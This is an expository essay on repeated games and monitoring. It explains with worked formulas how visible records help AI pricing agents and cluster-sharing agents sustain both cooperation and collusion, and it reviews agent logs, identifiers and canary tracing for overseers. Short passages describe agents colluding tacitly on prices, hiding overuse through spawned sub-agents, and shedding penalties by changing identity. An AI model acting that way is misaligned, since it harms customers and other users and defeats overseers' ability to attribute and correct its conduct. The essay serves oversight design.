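# Visible machine actions: how transparency supports both cooperation and collusion

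## Repeated dealings, monitoring, and the line between cooperation and collusion

When the same parties deal with one another repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the others did before. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and they call what each player learns about the others' past actions monitoring. Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones and each lets an AI program set its price. Each program sees the other's price as soon as it changes. If one cuts its price to win customers, the other matches the cut within minutes, so cutting gains almost nothing and both prices stay high. Now suppose two AI agents work for different teams on a shared computing cluster, and each can see how many processors the other is using. If one takes more than its share, the other does the same, the cluster clogs, and both teams wait longer for their results, so both agents keep to their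 shares. In both cases, each side holds back because the other would see its move and respond. This helps both teams get their results sooner, but it also means that headphone buyers pay higher prices.

Economists have long used the theory of repeated games to explain both cooperation and collusion. The applications listed in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) include firms that collude to keep prices high and farmers who share pastures or irrigation systems. *Successfully Governing the Commons* describes a Peruvian village in the Andes where water is scarce, and where equitable and transparent arrangements give people a strong incentive to obey the rules and save water. According to the Academy, cooperation is harder when there are many participants, they interact rarely, their time horizon is short, or others cannot clearly observe their actions.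 AI agents often avoid the last difficulty because their actions tend to leave logs that other software can read.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest model of both pairs. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
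| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, A does better by defecting whatever B does, earning 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

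Now suppose they play repeatedly, with no known last round, and each sees exactly what the other did. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff in this one. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. It is lower when the game might end. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, an otherwise perfectly patient player has a discount factor of 0.9.

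Let both players use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until it observes a defection and then never cooperates again. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects earns 5 at once. The other player sees the defection and defects in every later round, and against a permanent defector the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round. The total is

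5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so **δ ≥ 1/2**. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down. The threshold is the same for a player who waits a few rounds before defecting, because the player faces the same choice in every round.

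Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, give a general form of the condition for such games. The temptation T is the one-time gain from defecting, here 5 − 3 = 2. The deterrence D is what the defector loses in each later round, here 3 − 1 = 2. Cooperation holds when δ is at least T / (T + D). The formula also fits an example in Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), which shows how patient players may need to be to cooperate. One player can choose 10 for each player, or take 100 and leave the other 1. The other can punish by reducing both payoffs to zero. The temptation is 90 and the deterrence only 10, so the threshold is 0.9.

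In Aumann's example, punishing forever also hurts the punisher, who might prefer to accept the payoff of 1 and not punish. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this weakness because once both players have switched to defecting, neither gains by cooperating while the other defects, so each would carry out the threat. Aumann explains that when punishment hurts the punisher, players can still make it credible by punishing anyone who fails to punish.

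In theory, cooperation also depends on having no known last round. If both players know how many rounds there are, both defect in the last one because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have none to lose in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how a finite length can shrink the set of equilibria, but note that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the number of rounds is large.

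### The same sums with customers in the room

The derivation holds whatever the moves are. For example, "cooperate" can mean charging the high price and "defect" charging the low price, with the payoffs as profits. Two sellers who both charge the high price earn 3 each. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the trade and earns 5 while the other earns nothing. If both charge the low price, they earn 1 each. By the same algebra, the sellers can sustain the high price when δ is at least 1/2. But here the gain comes from their customers, since the sellers together earn 6 a round instead of the 2 they would earn under competition. Customers who stop buying because of the high price also lose, and the sellers' profits don't include that loss.

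The threshold is the same in a more realistic market. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) consider two firms that sell an identical good at the same unit cost. The competitive price, which rivals would set in a single round if each maximised its own profit, then equals cost, so neither firm makes a profit. At a higher price the two split the profit. A firm that undercuts by a cent takes all of it for one round and gets nothing afterwards. The one-time gain from undercutting and the loss in each later round are both half of the total profit, so the threshold is 1/2. With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n for n firms, which is two thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten.

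Sellers that frequently revise their prices easily clear these thresholds if interest is the only reason they prefer money now to money later. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, the discount factor from one day to the next is above 0.999. But a pricing program's design determines how much weight it gives to the future. A program built to maximise only today's revenue has a discount factor of zero, so the prospect of a price war next week does not affect the prices it sets.

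Steady cooperation is one of many possible equilibria. Under the folk theorem, patient players who can observe one another can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the table above, either player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. The players can therefore sustain 3 each, or A can defect in every fourth round while B always cooperates, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 2.25. They can also both defect forever. Sellers can sustain prices anywhere from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory does not predict which outcome an industry will reach.

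### Three kinds of monitoring

Players in a repeated game need monitoring as well as patience to sustain cooperation, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) explain in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. However much players care about the future, they can't be rewarded or punished for what they do now unless later play can depend on it.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every past action exactly. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road come close, since each manager can read the other's price board. The threshold of 1/2 assumes perfect monitoring, so the defector in the derivation goes unpunished for exactly one round. A longer delay in detection or a chance of escaping notice would raise the threshold.

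Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past actions. Neighbours who share a water tank can all read its level, but a low level may mean that somebody took too much or the tank leaks. *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) gives the example of firms that cannot see how much their rivals produce but all see the market price, which falls when one firm overproduces and also when demand is weak.

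Under private monitoring, each player gets a signal the others do not see. Bhaskar and van Damme give the example of two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes. Each knows what it sent and what arrived. A trader who opens a crate of bad mangoes cannot tell whether the partner shipped poor fruit or good fruit spoiled on the way, and the partner does not know that the crate arrived bad. With a shared signal, both would learn at the same moment that a punishment is due, but with private signals, a trader who retaliates may look to the other like the one who started the quarrel.

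Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared public and private monitoring in a laboratory game. Each player's move produces a signal that is correct nine times in ten. In the public version both players see both signals, and in the private version each sees only the signal about the other's move. The noise is the same in both versions, but only players in the public version know what the other player saw.

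A player can also infer a rival's action without seeing it. When demand is steady, a shop that loses half its customers overnight can conclude that its competitor has cut prices, even without seeing the competitor's price list. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore judge a market's transparency by what firms can infer from the available data. By that standard, hiding a price feed from rivals may achieve little when demand is steady and a good deal when it is volatile.

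### What makes cooperation collusion

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. In *Theory of Collusion*, Buccirossi (2022) gives the narrower definition that competition economists use, in which firms coordinate their strategies in a way that raises prices and profits and lowers output. He adds that they may also coordinate on quality or innovation. The broader definition also applies outside markets. For example, the two agents on the computing cluster would be colluding if they divided the processors between themselves and crowded out a third team.

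Some cases are hard to classify under either definition. When fishing boats agree to catch less, they protect the stock but also raise this season's price of fish. Whether their customers lose overall depends on how much those customers gain from there still being fish in ten years. The players' payoffs alone are not enough to classify such a case, because the payoff table omits the customers, who pay the higher price.

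Tacit collusion occurs when rivals hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In Buccirossi's account, explicit collusion involves direct or indirect communication but does not require a formal contract. European law also recognises a "concerted practice", which is coordination without such a contract. Antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion. Tacit collusion may not count as collusion in the legal sense, and Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

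The inequality for δ is the same in both cases, since neither the temptation nor the deterrence depends on whether the sellers have talked. Talking helps them settle on one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Overgaard and Møllgaard distinguish communication about future intentions, which helps rivals agree on how to play, from information about past conduct, which helps them police what they have agreed. Two pricing programs that read each other's prices can police each other without communicating. Experiments are needed to test whether they would also reach a high price that way, because the equilibrium conditions only describe what would hold once they got there.

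### Rivals, customers and overseers

Who can read a record of actions matters as much as its accuracy. The derivation above relies on rivals seeing each other's actions, because a seller that sees a price cut can respond to it, and an agent that sees overuse can stop limiting its own use.

Showing prices to customers matters because they can switch sellers. If buyers cannot see that a shop has cut its price, the cut mostly gives a discount to people who would have bought there anyway, so the shop has little reason to make it. Once buyers can compare prices, undercutting is more profitable, but so is the rival's response, and the resulting price war costs both sellers more. Overgaard and Møllgaard show that either effect can be stronger, so visibility can make collusion easier or harder. They also doubt that a regulator can easily change what one side of a market sees without changing what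 the other side sees, since competitors can also read a price list posted for shoppers.

Overseers have authority over the players, as a competition agency, the manager of the cluster or the company that runs an agent does. They can penalise conduct that the players do not want to stop. For example, a competition agency can punish a whole cartel, while the cartel's members punish each other for cutting prices. On the cluster, the arrangement harms nobody outside it, so the manager and the agents both want to penalise any agent that takes too much.

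A competition agency can learn little from prices alone, though. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that no one can judge the strength of competition from rising, falling or matching prices without relating them to costs, and they recommend that agencies look instead at what firms communicate to one another. An official who had only the two headphone shops' price histories would see identical prices moving together, which would also happen if the shops were competing hard to sell the same product.

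## What is recorded about machine actions, and who can read it

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that outsiders see little of what AI agents do, partly because agents act too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision. It also argues that agents' actions are in some ways easier to read than those of human agents, because developers can build agents that keep detailed records of their own activity. These logs seem to bring agents' dealings close to perfect monitoring, but even a complete record is useless if the party that would have responded to it never reads it.

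### From an act to usable evidence

Suppose one of the two headphone shops cuts its price from €100 to €90. The other shop's program can punish the cut only if someone has recorded the new price in a format that software can read. The program must also have access to that record, be able to tell which shop set the price, and get this information soon enough for its response to hurt the first shop.

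Even a public price can go unlogged, because a web page usually shows only the current price. If a shop cuts its price for two hours between the daily checks made by a rival's software, the only record is in the shop's own database. A shop that knew when the checks happened could undercut the rival every night without starting a price war.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) that public price data does not by itself make a market transparent. Firms that want to check that competitors are keeping to a shared price still have to collect the data from every competitor, put it into a usable format and keep it current. Price comparison sites and programs that copy prices from web pages already do some of this work. The OECD also describes a prototype that read petrol stations' price boards from phone pictures.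 In a test on 52 images, it found the board in 92.3 per cent of cases and read the prices correctly in 87.7 per cent. A misread digit can look like a price cut, so such errors could lead firms to punish a competitor that had not lowered its price.

Auctioneers sometimes keep bids secret on purpose. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret offer, so a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). In an open ascending auction, the others see the bid and can retaliate at once.

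Without attribution, a player knows that somebody defected but not whom to punish. If a seller on a crowded marketplace loses sales to an unknown discounter, it can respond only by cutting its own price, which also hurts the sellers who did not cut theirs. On the computing cluster, an agent that sees the queue growing but cannot see who is filling it can respond only by taking more processors itself.

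If firms observe a rival's actions only after a substantial delay, retaliation comes equally late and may be too weak to deter defection, according to the European Commission's merger guidelines, which Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) cite in *Algorithmic Collusion*. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 shows how much the delay can matter. Deterring a defection that comes to light after one round requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. If the defection stays hidden for two rounds, the defector collects 5 twice and the threshold rises to 0.71. If it stays hidden for ten, the threshold is 0.93.

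### Posted prices

Prices on public web pages come closest to passing every step, and the OECD's 2017 report builds its main argument on them. A pricing algorithm needs detailed, current market data, so a firm that adopts one has a strong reason to collect it automatically. Once a few firms gain an advantage this way, the rest must follow or risk losing the market. Every seller ends up watching competitors' prices and customers' choices in real time.

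The report then shows that in a perfectly transparent market, collusion is always sustainable as the delay before retaliation shrinks to zero. A shorter delay moves the discount factor for one round closer to 1, while the threshold for collusion, 1 − 1/n, stays below 1 for any number of sellers n. Ezrachi and Stucke expect a milder version of this effect, with tacit collusion spreading from markets with two large sellers to some with five or six.

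The OECD has major reservations about the result. Real markets are seldom perfectly transparent, retaliation is never instantaneous, and sellers that could sustain a high price may still fail to reach one. When there are many firms, each would rather stay out of the cartel and sell just below the cartel's price. Algorithms may also hinder collusion by speeding up innovation and by giving some firms lower costs than others, which makes it harder for firms to settle on a common price. The report classifies algorithms' effects on transparency and on the frequency of interaction as favourable to collusion, but reaches no conclusion about their overall effect.

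The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) reports that about half of the respondents to a European Commission inquiry into e-commerce tracked competitors' prices online. The share has probably grown since then, but the figure suggests that prices can be public for some time before most rivals collect them. This is one reason why governments' fuel-price feeds, which collect the prices for them, make a useful test.

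### Shared ledgers

A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can rewrite it. On Bitcoin, everyone can read the details of every transfer except the identities of the parties, who appear only as addresses. Logging, format and access are therefore close to ideal, but attribution is weak.

Cong and He (2017), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, use a repeated game to work out how such a ledger affects competition. Two established sellers offer a service such as money transfers. In each period, buyers turn up with probability λ, and the sellers quote them prices privately. Each seller sees only its own customers, so a seller that gets none cannot tell whether nobody was buying or the other seller undercut it. To protect a high price, the two must start a price war whenever either gets no customers, so some price wars break out even though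 neither cheated.

This is in effect imperfect public monitoring, even though each seller observes only its own shop. When one seller has no customers, the other has either all of them or none, so both know that a price war is due.

Suppose the sellers help keep the records on a shared ledger. The system contacts the record-keepers to confirm that a service reached its buyer, so a seller that receives a request learns that buyers came, without needing to see any price. If it had no customers itself, it knows that the other seller took them. Price wars then start only when a seller has really cheated, which makes the high price more profitable and easier to maintain.

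The size of the effect is easiest to see when the two sellers are equally good, split the buyers evenly and punish a defection for ever. Cong and He's conditions then reduce to these:

without the ledger: δ ≥ 1 / (2λ)

with the ledger: δ ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If buyers come in every period, sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to sustain the high price, with or without the ledger, as under perfect monitoring. If buyers come in six periods out of ten, the threshold is 0.83 without the ledger and 0.63 with it. If they come half the time or less, sellers cannot sustain the high price without the ledger, however patient they are. With the ledger, sellers whose buyers come in four periods out of ten need a discount factor of only 0.71.

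The same ledger lets an honest newcomer enter the market. Buyers cannot tell an honest entrant from a fraudulent one, and in the model's traditional market no contract can make payment depend on delivery, so they stay with the sellers they know. Once the ledger records delivery, the entrant can offer a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. Buyers pay if the service arrives and receive a tiny sum if it does not. A fraudulent seller could only lose money on that offer, so making it proves the entrant is honest. Three sellers then compete instead of two, and buyers gain.

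How well buyers do depends on which equilibrium the three sellers reach. If the sellers compete, buyers do better than they did without the ledger. If the sellers reach the equilibrium that pays them most, the best seller serves each buyer and total welfare rises, but buyers keep less than in any equilibrium without the ledger. Patient sellers can sustain either outcome.

Cong and He's remedy is to separate the parties that keep the records from the sellers that use them. Partial separation would achieve little. If the system contacts a seller about each transaction with a probability of one in a hundred, the seller still has a more than 99 per cent chance of learning that buyers came in a period with 500 transactions. Full separation has a drawback, because firms in the same trade are often the best qualified to check a record. Cong and He also suggest giving regulators a place on the ledger,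 so that they see what the sellers see as it happens. Their model assumes that sellers are among the parties contacted. On a ledger where they are not, the result about collusion largely disappears.

### Logs that the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help to identify situations in which a system poses a risk, and help its provider and users to monitor how it works. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

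Article 19 of the EU AI Act, *Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The guide *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that deploy the systems. An authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21. None of these duties gives competitors access, so the logs help an overseer investigate without helping sellers check whether a rival is keeping to a price. Investigating this way is slow, though, because the authority has to know what to ask for, and the logs may be gone if nobody requests them within six months.

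The duties also don't cover most programs that set prices. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing only for individuals' life and health insurance, so a program that prices headphones is not covered. The duties have not yet begun, either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

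### Identifiers and logs for agents

An AI agent that books travel, buys goods and writes to other agents leaves traces with many companies, none of which sees them all. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to connect these traces. An agent identifier is a mark on what the agent sends, such as a line in its request to a website. It may show only that an agent is involved, or it may point to a particular agent and to a card listing its permissions, its test results and the people responsible for it. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. Real-time monitoring flags suspicious behaviour as it happens, without requiring anyone to store a log.

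Who can read these records is a design choice. The company that runs an agent can in principle see everything the agent receives and does, while a booking site sees only the requests that reach it. Two agents that deal with each other therefore start out with private monitoring, where each side sees only part of what happened, unless somebody pools the logs. Some customers prefer that no logs be kept. Chan, Ezell and colleagues report that cloud providers already sold no-logging terms to some business customers, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. When people run downloadable models on their own machines, the deployer has no record of what the models do.

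The paper suggests that a monitoring system could use identifiers to detect collusion among agents, for example by looking for prices that move together. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, as in the example of the two headphone shops, so statistical tests on logged prices have to distinguish it from hard competition.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why today's tools are not enough to establish who did what. A login token works for one service, so it cannot link an agent's dealings with different companies or link a helper program to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. The paper proposes agent IDs that would make these links, and a process for tying an agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it when a legal case requires, much as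 internet providers hand over customer details in criminal investigations.

Who can read an agent's ID considerably affects collusion. If every agent carried a permanent ID that anyone could read, rivals could follow one another's agents from market to market and punish a price cut in one market by cutting prices in another. If only an intermediary held the names, an overseer would still know whom to fine, but rivals would gain little.

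*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that carry no ID. It plants a distinctive marker, called a canary, in content that the unknown agent reads, and the company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the marker. When nobody tried to hide, the search almost always found simple word markers. For hostile agents, the paper uses markers that survive paraphrasing and that an agent can't remove without doing its task worse. The method depends on a supplier that keeps searchable records and cooperates, and investigators get the answer well after the event.

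Agents from different companies often still lack the shared format that the second step requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists developing and standardising agent protocols among the main challenges, and describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than the rest.

### What the records leave out

Even a good record of posted prices omits the prices that sellers quote in private. A shop can display €100 and offer a large buyer €85 by email, which is the kind of discount a cartel most wants to detect. The record can also miss personalised prices on the open web. Sellers can set prices by a visitor's location, browsing history and past purchases, as the OECD's report describes, so a rival's software may record only the price meant for a visitor like itself and miss a cut that thousands of customers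 are getting.

Most records also omit reasons. A price history looks the same whether a shop cut its price to take customers from a rival, to clear old stock or because of a bug. The OECD expects powerful algorithms to get better at telling a deliberate defection from a mistake or a reaction to the market, which would reduce needless retaliation between sellers. An agent's log can include its written reasoning, but the company that runs the agent normally keeps that log, so rivals can't read it.

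Agents can change identities faster than reputations form. Idowu and colleagues note that anyone can easily copy or slightly modify an agent, so a developer whose "Model A" has been penalised can return with a "Model A.1" that has a clean record. In the formula T / (T + D), this reduces the deterrence D to zero and raises the threshold to 1, so no player is patient enough for cooperation to hold. The danger is greatest where a name is worth little, as with an anonymous marketplace account that loses nothing by being replaced. A shop with a known brand would lose its customers along with its bad record if it changed its name.

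An agent's record can also omit work it passes to sub-agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when one agent had created another. On the computing cluster, an agent could keep its own use within its share and start five helpers that each add a little more use. The log would list six modest users and would not show that one agent had exceeded its share through the others.

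Records can also mislead. A tamper-proof ledger preserves whatever people wrote into it, whether or not it was true. In Cong and He's model, the record-keepers receive noisy information and may have reasons to misreport, so the ledger becomes reliable only by averaging many of their reports. Involving more record-keepers also spreads the information to the sellers, so greater accuracy comes with less secrecy. Real entries can deceive too. US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with using a program that placed large sell orders and cancelled them just before they went through. Other traders saw genuine orders on a fast, public record, took them for a sign of falling prices, and sold. By the OECD's account, he made about 40 million dollars in four years from such methods. Certificates don't always prevent deception. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that TrustArc, a company that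 certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them at all.

The table sorts the examples by what the players themselves learn about one another, and then by who else can read the record.

| Record | Monitoring among the players | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices, the same for every buyer, which rivals' software reads continually | Close to perfect | Rivals, customers and overseers |
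| Personalised prices | Private: each seller sees only the prices its own software receives | Each customer sees one price; rivals see a sample |
| Private quotes in Cong and He's market without a ledger | Imperfect public in effect: an empty shop may mean cheating or no buyers | Each seller sees its own customers |
| Shared ledger with the sellers as record-keepers | Perfect, as far as detecting cheating goes | Rivals, and overseers if they have a place on the ledger |
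| Bitcoin's public ledger | Perfect for transfers, but not for who made them | Anyone |
| EU AI Act logs | Private: no firm sees a rival's log | Overseers on request, besides the firms that keep the logs |
| Agent identifiers | Private unless the same ID is readable everywhere | The other party to a deal, and overseers where the ID leads to a name |
| Agents' activity logs | Private: each company holds its own part | The companies that run the agents or supply their tools, and investigators |

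## Theory: why better monitoring sustains more cooperation and more collusion

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the main threat to a cartel is the secret discount, such as a lower price quoted privately to a large buyer. He assumed that sellers in a concentrated market want to collude and asked why they often fail. Each member earns more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it, so members have to monitor one another's prices. Once rivals detect a cut, they match it and the advantage disappears. If they detect cuts slowly or miss many of them, the cartel has to set its price only a little above the competitive level, where cheating gains little, or limit itself to the part of the market it can watch.

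Cartel members are more likely to learn of a secret discount when it goes to many buyers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some rival hears of any one secret discount. If a seller gives the discount to n customers, a rival hears of at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 customers and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. Stigler concluded that cartel members often keep to the agreed price with small buyers but secretly undercut it for large ones, such as chain stores. He added that nobody had yet invented a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without any rival noticing, though personalised online prices now come close to doing this.

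A cartel can most easily monitor its members' prices when they sell to governments. Many governments open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's name and price. A cartel member can still win one contract by undercutting, but it cannot hide the price cut from the others. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices fully and correctly. He expected it to work badly in markets such as construction, where the important buyers keep changing.

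Elsewhere sellers have to infer cheating from lost customers, who also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to deciding whether a die is fair. If a player expects to lose 30 per cent of rounds, the chance of losing at least 40 per cent through bad luck alone is about 8 per cent over 50 rounds, about 2 per cent over 100 and almost zero over 1,000.

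Secret price cuts are easier to detect when there are more customers. In one of Stigler's examples, two sellers have customers who return nine times in ten. With 100 buyers, one seller can raise its sales by 4.2 per cent through secret cuts before the other becomes suspicious, but with 400 buyers it can raise them by only 2.1 per cent. Rivals can also detect cuts more easily if they pool information. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, a price cutter can increase its sales by about 50 per cent by taking a few customers from each rival, but by less than 29 per cent if the other nine share what they know. Stigler warned that a member of such a pool may itself be cutting prices, which makes the pooled information less reliable.

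Stigler had little evidence of his own for the theory. Among eight classes of steel sold in 1939, average discounts from the list price were larger where buyers paid more varied prices, and he took the variation as a sign that sellers knew little about the market. But discounts themselves make prices vary, and he did not think his data strongly supported the theory.

### When a defection may go unnoticed

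The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 can include secret cuts if we change one assumption. Suppose both players learn of a defection with probability q, and otherwise never learn of it. They cannot infer it from their own earnings, perhaps because those vary for other reasons. Both play grim trigger.

Cooperating is still worth 3 / (1 − δ). A player who defects once earns 5 now. With probability q, both players defect from then on, and with probability 1 − q, cooperation continues as if nothing had happened. The total is

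5 + δ × [q × 1 / (1 − δ) + (1 − q) × 3 / (1 − δ)].

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperation holds when 3 ≥ 5 − 2δ − 2qδ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q).

If players detect every defection, the threshold is 0.50, as before. It rises to 0.67 if they detect half of defections, 0.91 if they detect one in ten, and 0.99 if they detect one in a hundred. Players with a discount factor of 0.9 can therefore cooperate if they detect at least one defection in nine. In the general formula, the chance of detection, q, multiplies the deterrence, D, so T / (T + D) becomes T / (T + qD). Halving the chance of detection has the same effect as halving the punishment.

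*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives such a condition for two sellers who may differ in patience and in how well they watch each other. Collusion lasts only if each seller is patient enough, given the other's chance of noticing a price cut. One inattentive seller can therefore undo the collusion, because the other can cut its price with little risk of being caught.

### False alarms and price wars

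Records can also make honest play look like cheating, as when software misreads a digit on a petrol station's price board. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that both players see a false alarm. Under grim trigger, a single alarm ends cooperation for good, and mutual defection for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of cooperating is then

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

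which gives V = 23.8. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns this total into an average of about 2.38 a round, compared with 3 if there were no false alarms. Cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average before both players start punishing each other for something neither did.

They can do better by punishing for a limited time and then cooperating again. The punishment still has to be long enough to deter, and the length needed depends on how often a real defection sets off the alarm. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters defection, for the same discount factor and 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

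| Chance that a defection sets off the alarm | Shortest punishment that deters | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 rounds | 2.84 |
| 50% | 4 rounds | 2.73 |
| 30% | 8 rounds | 2.59 |
| 20% | Not even permanent punishment is enough | 1 |

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) uses this idea to explain price wars. In the model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and on demand that no firm observes directly. While the price stays above an agreed trigger, each firm produces its share of a restricted output. When the price falls below the trigger, all of them switch for a fixed period to their Cournot output, the amount each would produce in a single round to maximise its own profit given the others' output. Then they restrict output again.

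A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more at once, but also makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. The scheme holds when the extra profit exactly offsets the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so only low demand sets off price wars. The firms know this but go through with the price wars anyway, because if they let a low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and the restraint would end. A firm also can't gain by leaving a price war early, since its Cournot output is already its best response to the others.

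Green and Porter illustrate the pattern with an industry whose trade association publishes prices every week. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, a war breaks out about once a year and the industry spends a fifth of its time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Green and Porter show that recurring price wars can be part of a working cartel. Economists had often read them as a cartel breaking down and forming again, and some had concluded that regulators need not step in.

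They were cautious about how widely this applies. The model requires a stable industry in which firms can change only their output, share the same information and cannot single out a cheat. They also thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to settle on such a complicated scheme. Whether Q-learning programs, which learn prices or outputs by trial and error, would settle on such a scheme without an agreement is a question for experiments.

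A price war is a poor way to discipline a large group because it punishes everyone. Suppose 100 agents share a computing cluster, each has a 1 per cent chance per round of taking too much by mistake, and an alarm sounds whenever any of them does. The alarm then sounds in 63 per cent of rounds even though nobody means to cheat. With 1,000 agents it sounds in almost every round, so cheating on purpose barely changes the chance of punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that when players make independent mistakes like these, collective punishment works only if patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. Even with punishments aimed at individuals, the amount of information that cooperation requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of players.

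Random audits come close to the best use of limited information because each one shows what a particular player did. Large cartels also punish members individually. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 producers, monitors its members' sales and can fine rule-breakers or impound their syrup.

### What makes one signal better than another

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) gives the general result behind these examples. When all players see the same noisy signal, replacing it with a more informative one, at the same discount factor, preserves all the average payoffs they could already sustain and may add others.

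One signal is "more informative" than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing anything else about what the players did. For example, if reports on a player's move are right nine times in ten, reversing one in eight of them at random produces reports that are right eight times in ten. No one can recover the more accurate reports from the less accurate ones alone, because the less accurate ones don't contain the lost information.

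This also suggests why the theorem holds. Players with the better signal could add noise to it, using random numbers they can all see, and then play as they would have with the poorer one. They usually gain more by using the better signal directly. For example, if a defection sets off the alarm 90 per cent of the time, cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the average payoff under a two-round punishment from 2.84 to 2.97.

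Blackwell's test cannot rank many pairs of signals. Suppose one alarm catches 50 per cent of defections and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest rounds, while another catches 30 per cent and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent. Neither signal can be produced by adding noise to the other, so Kandori's theorem does not settle which is better for cooperation.

Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games*, rank some of these pairs for very patient players. They compare a signal that arrives every round with a more accurate one that arrives only occasionally. The occasional signal may not deter impatient players enough. Very patient players can wait for it and punish fewer innocent players, so they can sustain at least as much cooperation or collusion with it. An overseer choosing between a rough check of every agent log and a careful check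 of a few would face the same trade-off.

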